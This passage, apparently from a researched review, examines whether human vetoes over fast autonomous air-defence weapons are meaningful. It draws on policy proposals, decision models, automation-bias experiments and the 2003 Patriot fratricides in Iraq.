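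A soldier who got a decision wrong also makes a case for human judgment. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The snipers reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

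Ramos concludes that machines should inform but not make lethal decisions in ground combat. Software compares its inputs with learned patterns, while a soldier has to work out what people intend, such as whether a figure at a window is hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

The incident is odd evidence for human accuracy, since an experienced leader whose sources agreed still chose wrongly. Ramos also grants that an AI system able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. The incident better supports the point about responsibility. Ramos weighed the evidence and gave the order, so "it was my decision" was a truthful claim, and it would be much less true coming from an operator who had 3 seconds.

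Differences between infantry combat and missile defence also weaken the comparison. Ramos had hours of context, and the people in view might have been enemies, civilians or friends, whereas very little except a missile flies at 900 metres per second just above the waves. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, which covers much of rapid defence but not all of it. The sky above a strait with an airline route, or above an army whose own aircraft are returning, can be cluttered enough for intent to matter again.

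### Precedent

The fourth reason is that governments that accept a machine selecting and engaging targets in defence may find it easier to accept the same in attack. Elke Schwarz raises this worry more generally in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, and not only what makes a weapon legally compliant.

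Bode and Watts supply the most detailed evidence. Their catalogue covers 28 air defence systems: 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. At least 60 states have operated these systems. Bode and Watts chose them to represent all three types, the leading developers of autonomous weapons and the period since the 1970s. They deliberately included Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which campaigners had described as unproblematic, and three systems that had shot down airliners (Aegis, Buk and Tor).

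For each system, they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded two rough indicators of how much room the operator had: the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system could track and engage at once. They used only public material, including manufacturers' marketing, defence ministry factsheets, press reports and earlier databases. They then studied five failures in detail, three involving airliners and two involving Patriot.

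Many of the close-in weapons, including Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, reportedly responded in around six seconds. Russia's long-range S-400 took an estimated nine to ten seconds and could reportedly engage 36 targets at once. People who helped design India's ballistic missile defence said it was so automated that it might need a human only to abort an interception.

Decades of small changes, rather than any single upgrade, moved operators from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Bode and Watts describe their remaining role as minimal and yet "impossibly complex". The operator has little to do while the system works normally, but must notice within seconds when it goes wrong, often without understanding how it reached its conclusion. They argue that even where the rules require approval before each shot, machine speed can turn that approval into a veto with a time limit.

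From this they infer that a norm has emerged in which militaries treat the operator's reduced role as appropriate, without public debate on whether it is. If diplomats write "meaningful human control" into a treaty while regarding these weapons as examples of it, the treaty could permit equally weak control elsewhere.

The catalogue can't support that whole argument. Companies often play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down before the United Nations, and neither they nor defence ministries are likely to publicise failed tests. Rules of engagement also change and are seldom public, so the catalogue shows what a weapon can do in automatic mode but not how often crews use that mode. Bode and Watts call the entries indicative. They picked the five detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so those cases can't show how often an operator prevented a disaster. A study of air defence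 also can't establish that its norms spread to other weapons. That would require evidence that the people who approved an offensive weapon relied on the defensive example.

There are some signs of drift. The Russian exporter of the AK-630M-2, an upgraded close-in naval gun, advertises it for use against "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore". Autonomous attacks have also begun. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. According to a Ukrainian drone maker, AI had identified the targets. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which drones beyond their operators' control were searching for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its flight path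 and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Radio jamming and the pressures of that war could by themselves explain the use of such weapons, so these attacks don't show that defensive autonomy led to offensive autonomy.

An earlier British decision supports the opposite conclusion. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, one version of the Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. Britain had already accepted Phalanx guns on its warships, but this had not led it to accept a missile that chose its own targets over land.

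The precedent argument can even favour declared autonomy. A state might say that a weapon is autonomous and that it permits this only because the targets are incoming missiles. That would set a narrower precedent than calling a six-second veto "human control", since anyone could later apply that label to an attack drone. The danger that Bode and Watts describe comes largely from practices that nobody has openly acknowledged.

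They don't draw that conclusion, though. They call the present control "meaningless" and want international law to make it real, so they belong to neither camp. They also reject the idea that human judgment in designing the weapon or deciding where to use it can make up for poor control at the moment of firing. The difficulty with their position is that training and better displays would help an operator who has a minute, but wouldn't give more time to one who has six seconds. Read literally, their conditions would rule out automatic mode on the fastest weapons, and a ship's captain would then need some other way to stop an incoming missile.

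### Rules that accept a veto for some weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by not asking for the same control over every weapon. They first set out what the human is for: to stop malfunctions from harming civilians, to be someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. They then distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

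1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and engages the target, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and engages the target with no further human involvement.

By default, the proposal would allow only levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 4, the veto, might be acceptable only for weapons that only defend against objects, and the sample rule also requires a "sufficiently structured" setting. For weapons that attack people, level 3 would be the least human control allowed, and only in places without civilians, such as some deserts and stretches of the high seas. Weapons that can loiter, learn or swarm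 are harder to predict, which counts in favour of level 1 or 2.

This permits Phalanx and Iron Dome without also permitting attack drones, but the veto itself contributes little to that result. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervising ever faster offensive weapons would leave "only the illusion of meaningful human control", and that automation bias gets worse when a person can do nothing except override. Both problems also apply to a six-second gun. That gun is tolerable mainly because it shoots at missiles within a limited area. Amoroso and Tamburrini nearly concede this, because they would accept level 5 if the limits on space and time were so tight that the targeting decision could reliably be traced to a human. A captain who activates an Auto-Special rule for one sector and one hour might meet that condition without a usable veto.

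The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, made a similar proposal in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour is unpredictable by design, and allow others under constraints that include a human supervisor able to intervene in time. The practical difference is that Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the strictest levels of control to weapons that no rule mentions, while the ICRC has no such default. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on its law and policy blog, renews the call for a specific ban, aimed at anti-personnel systems and not at missile defence.

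In a 2023 review of US policy, Human Rights Watch calls for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. It also calls for meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. Yet it concedes that the US exemption from senior review "may be legitimate" for systems that fire at objects, not people, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, went further in 2020, judging that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, aim at munitions and offer a chance to override.

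So some of the most committed opponents of autonomous weapons are willing to tolerate rapid missile defence. If the override is nominal, their tolerance rests on the tight limits and the type of target. But restricting a weapon to objects protects people less than it seems to. When a weapon mistakes an airliner for a missile, its crew still believes it is firing at an object, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was searching for fuel canisters.

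### False assurance

The most damaging reply to all four reasons, which builds on Davidovic's worry about pretend control, is that people who trust an ineffective veto may relax the safeguards that do work. Suppose a commander believes that the operator will catch half of all wrong shots, and so leaves the weapon on in airspace with twice the friendly traffic. If the operator really catches one in 20, the expected number of wrong shots is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 times what it would have been with no veto and the original traffic, because the commander's trust in the operator has caused more wrong shots than the operator has stopped.

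The public can be misled in the same way. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British defence ministry, told Parliament that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Listeners would learn that there was a formal step, but not whether the person had six seconds or sixty. Bode and Watts quote the writer Mike Ryder, who describes the human operator as a "form of ethical cover" for an act that is almost wholly mechanical. This weakens the argument from legitimacy most, because public trust that depends on a misunderstanding may not survive the first inquiry into the shooting down of an airliner.

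The friction argument is stronger, because a stop switch can prevent the fourth wrong shot whatever the public believes about the first. Supporters can also keep the veto while being honest about its limits. Bode and Watts recommend that states disclose their actual operating practices. A navy could tell a parliamentary committee how long the veto window usually is in each mode, and which shots it doesn't expect an operator to stop. For the fastest engagements, this would amount to declaring the weapon autonomous.

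The two camps would still disagree about slower engagements, where the operator has perhaps 20 to 60 seconds and the veto is weak but still has some effect. In these cases, the argument for requiring approval depends on how many wrong shots a hurried operator catches for each correct shot they delay or block.

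## Models and laboratory experiments on what a supervisor adds

A hurried operator will stop some wrong shots and some right ones. Let *p* now be the share of the weapon's proposed shots that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong shots that the operator stops, and *f* the share of right shots that the operator also stops. As before, *C* is the cost of a wrong shot, and *L* is the cost of a missile that gets through. The veto does more good than harm when

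*p* × *h* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a weapon proposes 5,000 engagements and 0.2 percent of them, or ten, are wrong. An operator who stops 10 percent of the wrong shots and 0.5 percent of the right ones prevents one wrong shot and blocks about 25 valid intercepts. The veto then does more good than harm only if a wrong shot is more than about 25 times as bad as a missed intercept. If a wrong shot kills 200 people in an airliner, a missed intercept would have to lead to fewer than eight deaths on average. That could be true of mortar rounds falling on a large base, but is unlikely to be true of anti-ship missiles.

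The table keeps *p* at 0.2 percent and gives the break-even point, which is how many times worse than a missed intercept a wrong shot must be before the veto does more good than harm.

| Wrong shots stopped (*h*) | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 5 | 25 | 250 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 50 |

A very weak veto can be worth keeping if the operator almost never blocks good shots. An operator who catches one wrong shot in 50 but blocks only one right shot in 1,000 does as well by this measure as the one in the first example. The share of proposed shots that are wrong, which depends on the airspace, matters just as much. If it is 2 percent, the first operator's break-even point falls from 25 to about 2.5.

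An operator who can't tell right shots from wrong ones stops both at the same rate, so the vetoes break even only if a wrong shot is 499 times as bad as a stopped right one. If it were that bad, the weapon should not be firing at all, so random vetoes are never useful.

Control by consent has a further disadvantage when time runs out. Suppose the first operator fails to reach a decision in 5 percent of engagements. Under control by exception, the weapon fires in those engagements, and the break-even point stays at 25. Under control by consent, it holds fire in all of them, whether the shot would have been right or wrong, and the break-even point rises to about 190.

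Telling the operator to be more suspicious raises both *h* and *f*, so it doesn't solve the problem. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people and instruments pick out signals from noise, separates a detector's readiness to respond from its *sensitivity*, or *d′*, which is the distance between the average evidence from the two kinds of case, measured in standard deviations. In the usual version of the theory, which assumes bell curves of equal width, the first operator has a *d′* of about 1.3. If that operator becomes suspicious enough to stop half of all wrong shots, *f* rises to almost 10 percent and the break-even point to about 98. To stop half of the wrong shots while keeping *f* at 0.5 percent, the operator would need a *d′* of about 2.6, which requires better information.

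### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much of what a human and a machine do together comes from the human. They are engineers at Tel Aviv University, and autonomous weapons are their main example. By responsibility they mean *causal responsibility*, a person's actual contribution to the outcome, as opposed to the duties in the job description. Their formula is

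Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *Z* is the action finally carried out, such as engaging a track or leaving it alone.
- *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ are the *m* measurements the machine takes.
- *Y*ₐ is the machine's analysis, a probability for each possible state of the world.
- *Y*ₛ is the action the machine selects.
- *H*(*Z*) is the *entropy* of *Z*, a measure of how uncertain the action is before anyone knows anything about the case. It equals −Σ P(*z*) log₂ P(*z*), where P(*z*) is the probability of each possible action *z*. A fifty-fifty choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.
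- The vertical bar means "given". The top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything inside the machine.

The remaining uncertainty must come from the human, so the ratio is the human's share. For a weapon that puts one label on each track and leaves the final choice to the operator, the formula reduces to

Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] ÷ *H*(*X*)

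Here *X* is the operator's choice to engage or abort, *Y* is the machine's label, and *H*(*X*, *Y*) is their joint entropy.

Suppose the machine labels 50 of 100 tracks as targets, and the operator engages 45 of those and 5 of the other 50. The operator engages half the tracks overall, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Once we know the label, we can predict the operator's choice nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the operator's share is 47 percent. If the operator always agreed with the machine, knowing the label would leave no uncertainty and the share would be zero. This would be true even if the operator had studied every track carefully, because the same shots would have happened without the operator.

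The score measures the operator's influence, not usefulness. An operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. One who reversed every label would score zero, because every choice would be predictable from the label.

The weak veto from the first example can also be worth having even when the operator's share of the outcome is small. If the example also includes 9,000 tracks that the machine leaves alone and the operator never fires at, that share is about 1 percent. The veto is still worth having if a wrong shot is more than 25 times as bad as a missed intercept. A low share is therefore a good reason not to treat the operator as the one who decides the weapon's shots, but it doesn't show that the veto should be removed.

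Douer and Meyer then calculate what share a perfectly rational operator would have. In their main example, one track in five is a target, and the human and the machine each have independent evidence. The human share falls below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the human's. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

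One of their results is more favourable to the human. If an operator and a designer disagree about how bad different mistakes are, a rational operator should rely less on the machine, even when it is much more sensitive than the human. The designer might care most about missiles that get through, for example, and the operator about shooting down airliners. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the human share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent once their decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. The operator then contributes different priorities as well as extra information. A supporter of declared autonomy could reply that a commander should settle those priorities in advance instead of leaving them to whoever is on watch.

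The model also scores consent and exception the same, because the same information flows between human and machine in both. Douer and Meyer say that they ignore time. This is a serious omission for rapid defence, since the two arrangements differ mainly in what happens when time runs out. The model also assumes that the operator knows exactly how good the machine is and that neither changes through learning or fatigue.

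### When people trust themselves too much

Real people depart from the rational share. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors. A rectangle appeared on the screen for 30 seconds, and the student had to judge whether it came from a batch of short, intact items or long, defective ones. The lengths overlapped, so nobody could be certain. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

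The experimenters controlled how hard the lengths were to tell apart and how accurate the light was, giving each a *d′* of either 1 or 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with each of two lights, and the first 50 were mainly practice.

| Student's *d′* | Light's *d′* | Rational human share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

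The second row most resembles a person supervising a fast, accurate weapon. These students should have left nearly everything to the light, but they kept almost half of the decision for themselves. Their involvement lowered the combined *d′* to 2.0, from the 2.3 they would have had by copying the light every time. A second experiment with 30 students repeated that condition and found a measured share of 43 percent.

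It also tested a light set to different priorities from the students'. The experimenters gave avoiding missed defects far more weight than avoiding false alarms, so the light showed red in 80 percent of trials and only about half of the items it flagged were defective. The rational share rose to 73 percent, and students took 85 percent. They relied on this light less, as the model predicts, but perhaps because they thought it was poor. On a seven-point scale they rated its ability to classify items at 3.6, against 5.9 for the light set to their own priorities, although both had a *d′* of 2.3. They also made far too little use of its green signal, which was right 99 percent of the time.

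Students with poor information and a good aid overruled the aid too often, which complicates the usual fear that operators will accept whatever the computer tells them. But the students got feedback after every trial, which a missile crew rarely gets in combat, and they had 30 seconds, far longer than the 12-second veto window against a fast missile.

Afterwards the students rated how much they had contributed. Across the six conditions, their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured share, although their opinion of the light's quality influenced the ratings more than their actual behavior did. They judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a related demonstration of the model, instead found a bias toward attributing more responsibility to someone else than to oneself. If investigators share that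 bias, they will tend to overestimate what a crew could have done.

### Judging one past shot

The ResQu score is an average over many cases, so an inquiry cannot use it to determine what one operator contributed to one shot. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two further measures for single events. They cover cases in which the human made the choice. If the machine carried out the action alone, as when a car brakes automatically, the human's comparative contribution is zero.

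The first concerns information. The analyst works out three sets of probabilities: what a rational operator would have believed from the machine's information alone (*x*ₐS), from the operator's own observations alone (*x*ₐH), and from both together (*x*ₐ). The human share is

Resp(*x*ₐ) = *D*(*x*ₐ, *x*ₐS) ÷ [*D*(*x*ₐ, *x*ₐS) + *D*(*x*ₐ, *x*ₐH)]

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the combined belief is the same as the machine's, the human share is zero.

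The second measure is how reasonable the choice was. It compares the expected benefit, or utility, of the chosen action with that of the best available action, given what the operator knew:

Reasonableness = *e*^(utility of the chosen action) ÷ *e*^(utility of the best action)

The best choice scores 1, and worse choices score less.

Together the two measures can describe the case that critics of nominal vetoes have in mind, in which an operator acts sensibly but adds nothing. An operator who saw only the word "hostile", from a system that was usually right, would score zero on information but could score a full 1 on reasonableness for approving the shot.

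The second number, however, is too unreliable to use in court because it depends on the unit the analyst chooses. An action that falls one unit short of the best scores 0.37. If the analyst halves the unit, the same action falls two units short and scores 0.14. The ranking of actions is more informative than the score because it stays the same when the unit changes.

### Cadets, the public and a random adviser

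The newest experiment with a military sample, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested future officers rather than weapons crews. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

Each person had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer. In one condition, people received no advice. Everyone did ten rounds, five easier and five harder.

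In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was, as a good supervisor should. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

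Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether military education caused the difference. Cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but people who have barely learned a task may treat advice differently in ways the adjustment does not capture. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar.

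Kahn and colleagues report that both the public and the cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. It is meant to cover only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, roughly match a count of every easier round with AI advice. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

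The civilian sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that participants changed 23 percent of their answers after hearing advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those with some and 16 percent for those with the most. A short briefing on AI might therefore make operators more deferential before longer training makes them less so, but the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Switching also wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

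Skill at the task had a similar effect. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answer after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. This supports training operators to identify aircraft as well as teaching them about automation.

Participants deferred far more in two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports both. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.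 The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a talking, humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine with a text box. People who thought the robot more intelligent deferred more.

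These rates are not directly comparable with the cadets'. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, while the 8.3 percent covers all wrong advice, including advice that matched the cadet's own mistake. But there is probably also a real difference. In the easier rounds, the cadets could see enough features to identify the aircraft, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Those participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so time pressure does not explain why they deferred to the robot. People with no evidence of their own have little reason to reject a machine's confident advice, and a longer veto window would not change that.

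Their deference would also have been sensible if the robot had been accurate. Suppose an operator can identify 72 percent of tracks correctly without help and vetoes every shot that seems wrong. That operator would stop 72 percent of wrong shots and 28 percent of right ones. If only 0.2 percent of proposed shots are wrong, the veto is worthwhile only when a wrong shot is at least about 194 times as bad as a missed intercept. Trusting the machine is usually better, but the operator needs a way to recognise the rare occasion when it isn't, and the participants had none.

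People's own accounts of how they use advice may not reveal the problem. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot's advice blindly. But moral dilemmas encourage people to argue with the adviser, whereas they expect a computer to be better than they are at tasks like identifying a track. A crew could sincerely distrust machines on ethical questions and still accept a computer's identification of a track as "hostile".

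### Professionals under consent and exception

Experiments with trained professionals come mostly from civil aviation and are older. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents. The cockpit automation proposed changes to the flight in response to instructions from air traffic control, and it needed the pilots' approval. Every descent included a conflict for the pilots to catch. Either the instruction contained goals that could not both be met, or the automation had carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

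The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. This weakens the case for control by consent, because experienced crews could approve each action without understanding what they were approving. The pilots did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction. Such faults are the most like a misclassified track, where the order to defend the ship is sound but the machine applies it to the wrong object.

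In their 2024 report comparing Patriot with Aegis, Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Airbus and Boeing cockpits: interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users. A display showing why the computer called a track hostile might therefore help a crew more than another approval button.

Control by exception has a different weakness, which is the timing of the intervention. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. A supervisor who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for evidence may leave too little time to act. In a 12-second veto window, an early intervention may come only a few seconds before a late one.

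In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most strongly preferred consent, mainly because it kept them in control, but they leaned towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. In rapid defence, time is short and workload is high, but the task is as critical as any, so the pilots' preferences don't settle which default a weapon should have.

The military experiments closest to this problem concern planning missile strikes. Researchers studying an interface for controlling and retargeting Tomahawk cruise missiles found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controller's performance and could encourage automation bias. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, then tested whether planners rely more on automation when hurried. Planners called on it more often but did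 not significantly change how they solved the problem. Time pressure may therefore increase reliance on the machine without making people abandon their own methods, at least when they choose when to ask for help. An air defence operator usually can't make that choice, because the computer's label is already on the screen.

### Rare errors and bored crews

That difference in sequence affects most of the AI experiments too. Kahn, Horowitz and Holbrook all asked people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's opinion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see any advice to reduce overtrust, but their own participants gave way even after committing to an answer. An operator who sees the machine's label first may not form an independent view at all.

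Errors are also far too common in the laboratory. Holbrook's robot disagreed with people half the time, regardless of the correct answer. The operator in the first example stops 10 percent of wrong shots and 0.5 percent of right ones. If half of all proposed shots were wrong, that operator would be worth having even if a wrong shot were much less serious than a missed intercept. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, a wrong shot would have to be 499 times as serious, relative to a missed intercept, for the operator to break even. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a veto that is worthwhile in the laboratory is worthwhile on a weapon, or the reverse. At most they can reuse the estimates of *h* and *f*, and those may change too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids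 whose accuracy varied. A crew that has watched a system make hundreds of correct identifications may be less ready to catch the next mistake than a student who has just seen several.

Measuring *h* at a realistic error rate would take a very long experiment. Showing one operator 20 wrong proposals at an error rate of 0.2 percent would take 10,000 engagements. At 20 seconds each, that is about 56 hours at the console, without the quiet hours between alerts that make real watches dull. A laboratory also cannot reproduce the fear of being hit or of shooting down an airliner. That fear might make an operator check more carefully, or it might make them accept the first answer on the screen.

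Trained crews have practice, colleagues to consult and knowledge of what normally flies nearby, which students lack. They may also have a habit of approving. A military could test the effects of both by inserting occasional false tracks into simulated watches over several months, without telling the crews when to expect them, and counting how many correct and mistaken shots the crews block.

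## The record of Patriot, Aegis, Phalanx and counter-rocket guns in use

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews dealt with real missiles, real friendly aircraft and long, dull watches, conditions that no laboratory can reproduce. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army fitted the weapon to its users, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US units. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were *fratricides*, mistaken attacks on friendly forces, and killed three airmen.

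### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. An electronic identification query got no reply, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry board thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery also lacked the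 codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and its crew could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had about one minute to decide, roughly the same as the veto window for the slower missile in the earlier calculation. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was heading for their radar, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A longer window would have helped only if they had seen a reason to use it. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official American account, US investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules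 of engagement.

### The F/A-18

The loss of the Tornado led commanders to start keeping Patriot's launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, the "second look" arrangement described earlier.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The director did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its PAC-3 interceptor, a newer type of Patriot missile with its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning to an aircraft carrier.

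The arrangement was weak because the same command readied a launcher and authorized firing, so nobody could prepare to shoot without also approving the shot.

US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different version. Its summary, as reported in a news story archived by the AI Incident Database, says that a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and that the coordination centre repeated the mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, though the summary did not say how. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The summary is too brief to settle the disagreement, but in both versions headquarters accepted an incorrect missile track.

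An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. It reasoned that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was a clear case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

The recommendation resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since the board blamed a person for not using an abort option during a confused emergency. The fit is imperfect because the director was not powerless and had given the order that set off the launch. A reprimand for giving an ambiguous order would have been easier to defend than one for failing to abort.

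### Decisions made before the war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

The board attributed the fratricides to three broader problems. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not Iraq, where there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended giving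 operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

By those figures, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were wrong. The second rate matters more for valuing a veto, because an operator decides on proposed shots, not flights. At an 18 percent error rate, the veto of the first hypothetical operator in the previous section is worth having even if a wrong shot is only about a quarter as bad as a missed intercept, whereas the earlier example required it to be 25 times as bad. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate, and they exclude any shots the crews refused, but they suggest that a weak veto can be worth much more in crowded airspace than that example implied.

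The board also counted a third fratricide, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy officer, identifies the aircraft as an F-16 that destroyed the battery's radar after the battery locked on to it. Another pilot later expressed relief that Patriot had one less radar to target friendly aircraft with. Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft can therefore also make pilots afraid of their own side's air defences.

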